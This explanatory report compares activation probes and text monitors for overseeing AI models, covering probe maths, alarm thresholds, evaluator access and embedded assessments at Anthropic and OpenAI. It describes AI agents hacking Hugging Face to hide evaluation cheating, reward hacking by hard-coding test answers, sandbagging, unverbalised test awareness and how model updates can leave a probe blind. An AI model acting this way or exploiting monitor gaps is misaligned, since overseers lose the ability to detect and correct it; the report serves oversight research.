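# Practical limits on monitoring an AI system through its internal activations: access, model updates and auditability

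## What does a probe need that a text monitor does not?

Companies that deploy large language models use two kinds of automatic monitor to catch users who want help with cyberattacks or weapons, and to catch models that deceive their users or cheat on their tasks. A *text monitor* is a second language model that reads the first model's input and output. *White-box monitoring* examines activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing text. It usually uses a *probe*, a small classifier that turns activations into a score for some property such as deception or harmful intent.

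Much of the appeal of probes is their low cost. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability can double the cost of the service. A probe instead reuses numbers that the monitored model has to compute anyway. Google now uses probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. A probe can also raise an alarm in the middle of an answer. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe one that scores every token as the model processes it.

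### From text to activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, attention brings information from the vectors of earlier tokens into a token's vector, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result. Both add their output to the existing vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every entry in its vocabulary and uses those scores to pick the next token.

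An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer for one token. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector, so a 1,000-token prompt produces 32,000 activations, or about 131 million numbers. Each token in such models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Many probes read the final token's vector because it is the only one that can draw on the whole input.

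The 4,096 numbers are a product of training, and no programmer assigned a meaning to any of them. But texts that share a property often produce activations that lie near one another, and a probe uses this to detect the property.

### How a probe computes its score

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image-recognition networks. They compared probes to thermometers, which take readings at many places without disturbing what they measure. A linear probe computes

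score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number, the offset. The dot product w·h multiplies each number in h by the matching weight and adds up the results. For an activation of 4,096 numbers the whole probe is 4,097 numbers. Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score measures how far h lies along it. Movement at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged, as Tsatsos (2026) notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*.

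Finding w and b requires examples with known answers. Tsatsos ran 450 prompts through the model, 250 safe and 200 unsafe. For each prompt, he took the activations at one layer and averaged them over the last eight tokens. The two common methods differ after this step.

Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and compares it with the label y, which is 1 for an unsafe prompt and 0 for a safe one. The penalty for each example is −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is much larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the average penalty, usually with an added term that penalizes large weights, as in the formula in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026). The problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best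 overall.

The difference of class means needs no search. To compute w, one subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) follows a common choice of offset, which puts the boundary halfway between the two averages.

Which method to prefer is not obvious. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied activations for true and false statements and pointed out that if an unrelated feature overlaps with truth in the activations, logistic regression tilts its fitted direction away from the truth direction to reduce the interference. Their mean-based probes classified about as accurately as logistic regression, and altering activations along the directions these probes found had more influence on the model's output.

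### An example in three dimensions

In an imaginary model, each activation has three numbers instead of 4,096. Two harmful requests give the activations (4, 4, 3) and (2, 2, 3), with mean (3, 3, 3). Two harmless ones give (2, 3, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with mean (1, 2, 1).

The difference between the means is (2, 1, 2). Its length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, and dividing by 3 gives w = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). Along w, the harmful mean is at 5 and the harmless mean is at 2. The halfway point is 3.5, so b = −3.5.

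A new request produces the activation h = (2, 5, 3). Then w·h = (4 + 5 + 6)/3 = 5, and the score is 5 − 3.5 = 1.5. The monitor raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold set by the operator, so with a threshold of zero, this request triggers an alarm. An activation of (3, 5, 2) would have the same score, because the difference between the two activations is perpendicular to w.

Suppose a person reads the request and finds it harmless, so its score of 1.5 was a false alarm. The four original examples score 2.5 and 0.5 (harmful) and −0.5 and −2.5 (harmless). No threshold classifies all five correctly, because the false alarm scores higher than one of the harmful requests. A threshold of 2, for example, would have prevented the false alarm but missed the harmful request at 0.5.

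### From scores to alarms

Researchers usually summarise a probe's performance with AUROC (some papers write AUC), which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the example, the harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless request, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

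To run a monitor, however, an operator needs a threshold as well as a good AUROC. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, stresses that an AUROC does not include a threshold, and that a probe can rank cases well and still be useless at the false-alarm rate the operator can tolerate. Choosing the threshold is a separate step that needs its own data. Alfano and colleagues set theirs so that the probe flagged at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set, which they kept apart from the training data.

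An operator who sets a probe's threshold at the highest score among a sample of harmless cases needs at least 59 cases to be 95% confident that no more than 5% of future harmless cases will exceed it. This minimum comes from Gao's formula, since 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95^n is below 0.05. The cases must also be independent and resemble future traffic. The second condition is easy to violate. A threshold that Tsatsos set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in one collection caught between 19% and 34% of the toxic prompts in another, with the same models and probes.

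Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a monitor checks a harmless session ten times, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies per token, per message or per session.

### How a text monitor works

A text monitor is a language model with a prompt that describes what to look for. The operator adds the transcript to the prompt, runs the model, and reads the reply. For OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers gave a simple prompt to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and had it examine another model's work on programming tasks, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The monitor flagged attempts to pass tests without solving the problem. OpenAI now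 uses this method routinely. According to its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (2026), the company monitors the model's full trajectories, including chains of thought, in internal use, and checks all external use in which the model operates tools.

The operator chooses what form a text monitor's reply takes. Kramár and colleagues had their text monitors return a plain decision, and Alfano and colleagues asked theirs for a whole number from 0 to 100. An operator can also ask for a verdict with written reasons. A text monitor that returns numbers needs a threshold, as a probe does, and Alfano and colleagues calibrated their probes and text monitors on the same conversations.

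### What each monitor depends on

| | Probe | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Activations at a fixed layer and token position | A transcript |
| Use of the monitored model | Someone must run it on the exact text | None, once the transcript exists |
| How the operator specifies the target | Labelled texts, passed through the monitored model | A written prompt |
| Threshold | Always, calibrated on that probe's scores | Only if the monitor returns a number |
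| Output | A number | A verdict, with a rationale if the operator asks for one |

A probe needs access to the model's activations, but the programs that serve language models to customers normally expose only the final vocabulary scores, as Khatri (2026) explains in *Undercurrent*, which describes a software library for attaching probes to such programs. To read activations, an engineer has to insert a hook, a piece of code that copies numbers out of a chosen layer during the computation. Serving programs also process many customers' requests in one batch and rearrange the batch at every step, so the software must track which row of numbers belongs to which customer. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, a naive hook on Llama-family models copies the output of the feed-forward network instead of the residual stream. A probe would still return a score, but it would be meaningless. Text filters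 don't need this access, so they work with any model, including one that the operator reaches only through an API, the interface over which customers send inputs and receive outputs.

An overseer who has a complete record and can run the same model can apply a probe after the fact, but a transcript alone is not enough. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a model's internal states by replaying the exact tokens through it. Monitors trained on the rebuilt states did almost as well as monitors trained on the originals.

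Layer and position matter because different places in the network carry different information. Marks and Tegmark took one model's activations at layer 15, over the full stop that ends each statement. When they used the last word instead, the activations sometimes mainly reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

Finally, a probe needs labelled texts, where a text monitor needs a written instruction. The Deception Team at the research organisation FAR.AI points out in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that text monitors build on language models with broad knowledge of the world, while a linear probe starts from random weights and can learn only features that lie along a direction in the activations. The probe therefore has to learn what to detect from labelled examples, which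 must be run through the monitored model to obtain activations. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on more than a million labelled stretches of conversation and ran all of them through their own model, including those that other models had written. Their probe is more complex than a linear probe (w·h + b), with about 350,000 adjustable numbers and a memory that carries over from token to token, but it has the same dependencies.

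### Weight access and activation access

Who can meet these requirements depends on what the developer shares. *Weight access* means having the model's parameters or being able to run code directly on them. Whoever has it can extract any activation, fit any probe and replay any transcript. *Activation access* is narrower. It means being able to obtain activations, or results computed from them, without necessarily holding the weights. A developer could grant it by returning chosen activations with each answer, or by running an outsider's probe on its own machines and sending back the scores. Software for this exists for open models. Researchers can use a library called NNsight to run their own code on models hosted remotely by a service called NDIF. *Black-box access*, which ordinary customers have, covers only inputs and outputs. It is enough for a text monitor, although the transcript may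 be incomplete. For example, OpenAI has suggested that developers could show users a summary of the chain of thought and withhold the original.

Each practical limit on probes follows from an entry in the table. A probe takes activations as its input, so an overseer with black-box access cannot run one. The values of w and b describe where two classes of text lie inside one version of one model, so further training can shift the activations until w and b no longer separate the classes. In the three-number example, an update that shifted every activation by (−2, −1, −2) would put the average harmful request exactly where the average harmless one used to be. The probe would score it −1.5 and raise no alarm, even though the text of the request was the same. A probe also returns only a number, so a person who receives an alarm gets no reasons for it.

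That last limit concerns *auditability*, how well a person can check a monitor, which involves two tasks. The first is to check the monitor as a whole by running it on cases with known answers and counting its errors. This works equally well for a probe and a text monitor, since AUROC and false-alarm rates require only scores and labels. The second is to check a particular alarm, which a reviewer has to do before suspending a customer or halting a model's work. A text monitor's rationale may point to a sentence in the transcript, which the reviewer can look up. For the probe in the example, the reviewer has a sum of 4/3 from the first number, 5/3 from the second and 2 from the third, minus 3.5. The reviewer can check all of the arithmetic, but none of the three numbers has a label saying what it represents, and a real model has thousands of such numbers.

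## Who can run a probe on a frontier model today?

The companies that build the strongest models mostly don't release the weights. Outsiders need the company's cooperation to run a probe on one of these closed models, and only a few have it. The table lists who can obtain activations, who decides whether they get access, and what a text monitor run by the same party could read.

| Party | Activations from a closed model? | Who decides | Text available to a monitor |
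|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | The developer | Everything it stores, including raw reasoning |
| Cloud host | Technically possible if the host runs the model | The developer, through the hosting contract | Traffic on its servers, if the contract allows |
| Business using the API | No | The developer | Its own inputs and outputs, often without the raw reasoning |
| Contracted evaluator | Rarely | The developer, through the evaluation contract | Test transcripts, often with raw reasoning |
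| Regulator | Not routinely | Usually the developer; the European Commission has a legal power to request access | Whatever the agreement or request covers |
| Incident investigator | Only if the developer cooperates | The developer | Whatever records the developer releases |
| Independent researcher | No | The developer | The researcher's own conversations with the model |

### Black, grey and white boxes

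Auditors classify access by how much of the model an outsider can see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels. Black-box access covers inputs and outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as input embeddings (the vectors a model looks up for its tokens), hidden activations, and log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens). White-box access is full access, including activations, gradients (which measure how a small change in each weight would change the result), and the ability to fine-tune the model.

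Auditors also use the term "outside-the-box access" for information about the model and its developer, such as documentation, source code, training data and internal test results. An evaluator can have much of this information without access to the model itself.

Activations appear under both grey-box and white-box access in these definitions, so the label on an agreement doesn't determine whether an evaluator can run a probe. One team with grey-box access might receive only log-probabilities, while another might receive the activations of every layer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to have access to "model internals" in proportion to the scope of the audit and the confidence it should provide. That leaves the details to each contract. A contract useful for probing would have to specify the layers, token positions and checkpoints covered,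 and whose prompts the evaluator may run.

The line between outputs and internals is itself less sharp than the labels suggest. In most models the vocabulary scores z come from the final vector h by a matrix multiplication, z = Uh, where U has one row for each vocabulary entry. A customer who received the whole list of scores could add them up with weights v, and

v·z = v·(Uh) = (Uᵀv)·h

which is a linear probe on the last layer with w = Uᵀv. Log-probabilities would do as well. They differ from the scores by a number that is the same for every entry, and this number cancels if the entries of v add up to zero. But APIs that return log-probabilities usually return only the few highest, which closes the route. Developers have a separate reason to be careful with them, since researchers have used log-probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, as Charnock and colleagues note.

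### The developer, its hosts and its customers

A developer can probe its own model without anyone's permission, as with Google's misuse probes on Gemini. However, it can probe only the checkpoints it has saved. If a customer's contract forbids the developer to store conversations, the probe has to run while the model is answering, because there is nothing to replay later.

Developers also sell access to closed models through cloud companies. A cloud company that runs the model on its own machines has the weights in its hardware's memory, so its engineers could in principle copy the activations, though encryption or hardware isolation can prevent this. The hosting contract determines whether they are allowed to. If the company keeps customers' traffic from the developer, the developer can probe the model's activations on that traffic only if the company runs the probe inside its serving program.

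A business that builds a product on a developer's API receives the model's text but not its activations. Fine-tuning through the API doesn't change this, because the altered weights stay with the developer. The business can run a text monitor on its own traffic without asking anyone. For white-box monitoring, it depends on whatever probe and threshold the developer has chosen, and it may learn only that a request was blocked.

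Charnock and colleagues list four reasons for developers to withhold activations: leaks of trade secrets, reverse engineering, theft of the weights, and the staff time that secure access requires. Even a single raw activation vector reveals the model's width, which equals the number of entries in the vector. Evaluators can also be targets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported two security incidents in 2026: attackers stole an API key for public models, and attackers later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

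Charnock and colleagues think that developers can probably manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms, personnel checks and interfaces that let an evaluator analyse a model without holding its weights. Sharing a probe score, which is a single number, is also less dangerous than sharing the weights, which would let a thief run the model indefinitely. The technical ways of sharing only scores need separate treatment.

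### Evaluators under contract

Some developers let specialist organisations test their models, usually shortly before release. These evaluators have mostly worked with text. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists what the company had given outside assessors: early checkpoints, selected internal results, models with fewer safety measures and, for several organisations, the raw chain of thought. It does not list access to activations. OpenAI also reviewed and approved the assessors' publications.

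A similar pattern held in early 2026, when each developer participating in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Some contracts may have allowed more access, since Brundage and colleagues point out that developers usually grant non-public access through custom contracts whose terms are rarely public.

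Charnock and colleagues also report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Access to activations would not have helped much in that time unless the evaluators already had labelled examples ready to run through the model.

The debate changed after July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for ways to get away with cheating on an evaluation, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo proposes placing outside evaluators inside the company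 with the same access as employees.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published on 21 September by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sets out what such an arrangement should include. It recommends that developers start at once and cover at least three areas: the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the permissions and security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the models. Assessments should be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating disputes. The paper also argues that a developer can give deeper access under stronger security controls when the evaluator works inside the company. This applies to probes, which an evaluator can run on a company computer without the weights or activations having to leave.

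#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The stated aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-member METR team received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

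*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six people at METR, a third-party evaluator, can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR team's risk analyses. If Anthropic's risk team can read activations with those tools, METR's team presumably can too.

An evaluator with access to a model may not be able to publish the evidence it gathers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after the announcement, examines how far AI speeds up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move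 faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted. Probe results from an unreleased model could easily be redacted on the same grounds, and readers would then see METR's conclusion without the scores behind it.

#### Four evaluators at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors. Depending on the evaluation, they can use some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers have, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible (terms quoted at length in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

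Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) aims to find out whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. Its questions are whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed.

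Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Its researchers will use the company's software to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training.

| Agreement | Team and timing | Publication | Access to model internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, announced October 2026 | METR publishes; Anthropic can require some redactions | Probably as far as Anthropic's own risk team has it |
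| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | Checkpoints and testing tools; activations not named in the quoted terms |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded interpretability researchers | Goodfire will publish findings; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers | Yes, explicitly |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned | Independent, with redactions and possible delays | Samples from checkpoints; activations not named in the quoted terms |
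| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Transluce controls the report; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Raw reasoning; activations not named |

Goodfire's agreement is the only one that expressly covers model internals, and the only one whose findings go first to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz remarks that it looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire has the skills for white-box monitoring, since it published probes in September that detect reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating on the task). But the agreements with evaluators whose main job is to judge OpenAI for the public mostly cover text and records.

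Some of those terms could allow more access. Apollo is to receive the tools and compute it needs for independent testing, and a probe could help with its question about detectable reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the team may use some of its own tools on the models and may ask for further access, which OpenAI can refuse. Transluce has promised to publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, so the answer to any request for activations should become public.

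Transluce and Apollo face different limits on what they can publish. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Both can say publicly how these limits affected their work. OpenAI does not pay Transluce for the pilot but covers the cost of compute.

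#### Does the pilot meet OpenAI's pledge?

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to this. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

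OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The disagreement is partly about which promise OpenAI's pilot should be judged against. According to Anthropic's summary of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and thinks it plausibly satisfies the accord, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, given that one of the four assessors has said the same about its own terms. The pilot also falls short of the continuous assessment that GovAI recommends, since Transluce's part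 lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months. However, Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

The dispute has continued since. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from determining definitively whether models might act against users.

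### Regulators and incident investigators

Government testers in the United States and Britain also work with developers by consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with these testers as voluntary. Such an agreement could include access to activations, but the developer can refuse.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, covers access for outside evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. "Appropriate" may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes".

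Charnock and colleagues propose matching these phrases to their three levels of access. Black-box access would count as best practice and might be enough for a minor update or a model with low systemic risk. Grey-box access would count as the state of the art and suit a large jump in capability. They place white-box access under the more innovative processes and suggest it for step changes in capability, or for evaluations that decide whether the developer releases the model. The proposal is not binding, and even if the Commission adopted it, a developer could meet the lowest level without giving evaluators access to any activations.

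Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model and to request access through an API or other appropriate technical means, including source code. The article does not mention activations, but "appropriate technical means" is broad enough that the Commission could plausibly ask for them. Only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use this power.

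American state laws focus on disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which a company can do without giving anyone access to its models. Illinois comes closer to requiring access, because its law mandates an annual third-party audit of security safeguards, according to CPO Magazine. Such an audit could in principle cover activations, but auditors can check many safeguards through documents, system logs and interviews, so the audit requirement alone does not oblige a developer to provide activations.

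An incident investigator needs more than a regulator making a general check, because replaying the events through a probe requires the exact checkpoint and text involved. The current public version may be a different model. If the incident happened during training, as Apollo says of the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, the relevant checkpoint may never have been public. In July 2026 METR outlined the questions that an outside investigation of such behaviour should answer and the access it might require. For now, an investigator depends on the developer to have kept the checkpoint and records, and to share them.

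### Models with open weights

Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can probe these models and publish the results without asking the developer.

The hardware needed can be estimated from the model's size. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 140 gigabytes. It fits on two 80-gigabyte graphics processors, with a little room left for the computation. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each needs a terabyte, or at least 13 such processors. A university group can rent these by the hour, and services that host open models for researchers reduce the burden further.

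Probing also takes far fewer resources than many other tests, because it only requires running the model and fitting a small classifier. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it estimated the worst that an attacker could do by fine-tuning them for harmful purposes. It asked outside assessors to review this work rather than repeat it, explaining that the experiments needed infrastructure that few organisations outside the major labs have.

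Open weights let outside researchers run a probe on their own prompts and check it freely, but they don't give researchers access to the conversations other people have with the model on their own machines. Anyone who runs the model can also alter it or leave out the probe, so no one can ensure that every copy is monitored. A company that keeps its model closed can monitor all the traffic it serves, but outsiders can't check its probe.

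A researcher also cannot fit a probe on an open model and apply it to a closed one through the API, because the API does not return activations. Even if it did, the two models' activation vectors may not have the same length. Results on open models can show that a method works in principle, but only a closed model's developer, or an evaluator with activation access, can test whether it works on that model.

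### When the reasoning is hidden

Access also limits text monitors. A monitor of a reasoning model is most useful when it can read the chain of thought, but many commercial APIs return only a summary of it or nothing. Agreements with evaluators suggest that developers guard the raw text closely. Transluce had to negotiate for raw chains of thought and lists them as part of its privileged access, and OpenAI had earlier given them to only some of its outside assessors.

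A summary of a model's reasoning can leave out what the monitor is looking for. Suppose an agent is asked to repair a program that fails its tests, and it writes in its reasoning that it will make the program recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers, without fixing the fault. A summary might say, accurately, that the agent adjusted the function so that the tests pass, which gives a text monitor little reason to raise an alarm. Another model usually writes the summary, so the overseer also has to trust that model to keep the incriminating sentence.

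In the OpenAI study described earlier, GPT-4o had access to the full chain of thought when it detected cheating. A developer can give a monitor that access using its own records, but a business that sees only summaries can't assume that its monitor would do as well.

Even so, the business is better off with a text monitor than with a probe. It still has the agent's final answer and, if the agent works on the business's own systems, the commands it ran and the files it changed. In the example, the code contains the test inputs and the prepared answers, so a monitor that reads the code could catch the cheating without seeing the agent's reasoning. The monitor would have more trouble detecting a harmful plan that the agent has not yet acted on. A probe might detect such a plan, but the business doesn't have the activations it would need to run one.

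## What does an overseer miss without access to activations?

Casper and colleagues, including Apollo Research staff, argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit (summarised in Apollo's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, 2024). Behaviour on some inputs is often a poor guide to behaviour on others. Test results can be unreliable, and when they reveal a fault, they offer few clues about how to fix it. An auditor with access to the internals can look for failures more efficiently, for example by altering activations directly instead of searching for a prompt that causes a failure. The auditor can also investigate whether a model behaves well for the right reasons.

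In May 2026, Apollo and AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, added the more specific reason that models increasingly recognise tests. This evaluation awareness could let a deceptive model behave well for its evaluators and differently after release. Models sometimes write in their chain of thought that a scenario looks like a test, which a text monitor can catch. But a model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it, and a text monitor would then miss it.

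*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research, 2026) recommends that developers give evaluators activations by default wherever there is reason to suspect evaluation awareness or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), even if the model rarely mentions tests. Apollo notes that the EU's Code of Practice already counts activations, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for a developer's in-house evaluators, and wants outside evaluators to have the same access.

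An experiment by Apollo and OpenAI suggests that evaluation awareness changes behaviour. They edited the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model, and measured how often it took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. This experiment needs more than black-box access, because ordinary customers can't edit a model's reasoning, but it doesn't need access to activations. The case for that access depends on how often models recognise tests without mentioning them in their reasoning, and on whether this affects what they do.

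### How often do models recognise a test without mentioning it?

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, Anthropic reports a measurement of evaluation awareness in its automated audits, in which another model plays the user in invented scenarios. Anthropic first removed transcripts whose scenario or system prompt mentioned evaluation or monitoring. For each remaining turn, an activation verbalizer (a language model that puts activations into words) described the activation at the colon that marks the start of the model's reply. A grader then checked the description for signs of evaluation awareness, such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation". Anthropic also graded the model's visible text for open mentions of a test.

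Of these turns, 83.0% showed no awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness. Signs of awareness appeared only in the activations in 6.5% of all turns, only in the text in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%. An overseer who read only the text would have found about one in seven of the aware turns.

In one scenario, the model was a shopping assistant for an illegal marketplace, and the user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused. It reasoned about nuclear proliferation and did not mention a test, but the verbalizer's description was "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation".

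The 6.5% is a share of turns, but 28.7% of conversations had at least one turn with unverbalised awareness. Anthropic also applied the method to 465 transcripts of its own staff using Claude Code, its programming tool. Only seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%, showed latent awareness, so the verbalizer does not report test awareness indiscriminately. Anthropic cautions that false positives could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

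These numbers support activation access in general more than they support probes. Anthropic also built a difference-of-means probe for evaluation awareness, using prompts that mentioned a test and prompts that did not. The probe was noisy, and its scores correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's descriptions. An evaluator who had the same activations but only that probe would not have arrived at the 6.5% figure.

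It is also unclear how much the silent awareness mattered. Its rate was especially high in some scenarios, including those that threatened the model with shutdown, but Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's alignment scores on them. Anthropic tested the effect more directly by subtracting vectors associated with test awareness from the activations of an early version of the model as it ran. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it. Deception barely changed, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with this intervention, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without it. Black-box tests probably made Mythos Preview look somewhat more resistant to misuse than it was, but the experiment did not uncover a hidden tendency towards serious deception.

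#### The 16% figure

Apollo also cites a rate of 16%, but this is for a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, and was counted differently. The test was whether the model takes destructive actions, such as deleting important files, while writing code. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and used a verbalizer to describe the activation at each one. A transcript counted if a grader found evaluation awareness in any of the 50 descriptions. The model never mentioned a test in its text.

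The 16% is the share of transcripts in which at least one of 50 tokens was flagged. If each token had an independent 0.35% chance of being flagged, that share would be 1 − 0.9965^50, or about 16%. Comparing this figure with the 6.5% for Mythos Preview does not show that Opus 4.6 was more suspicious.

Comparisons within the study are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the same method found awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also made the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic, and measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them. They warn that the percentages are not calibrated and that the any-of-50 rule is arbitrary. On a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, the method found less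 awareness than the model had openly expressed, because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

An overseer without activations can instead ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work too, but give two reasons to prefer activations. The question could prompt the model to put together clues it had not connected while answering, and a deceptive model might lie. Both concerns are reasonable, but the researchers did not compare the two methods, so it is unknown how much an evaluator with only the follow-up question would miss.

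The problem persists in newer models. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness, which it describes as "not always verbalized".

### Can more data replace deeper access?

An overseer who can't get activations may still be able to get more test cases or computing power. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026) measured how far these can make up for limited access.

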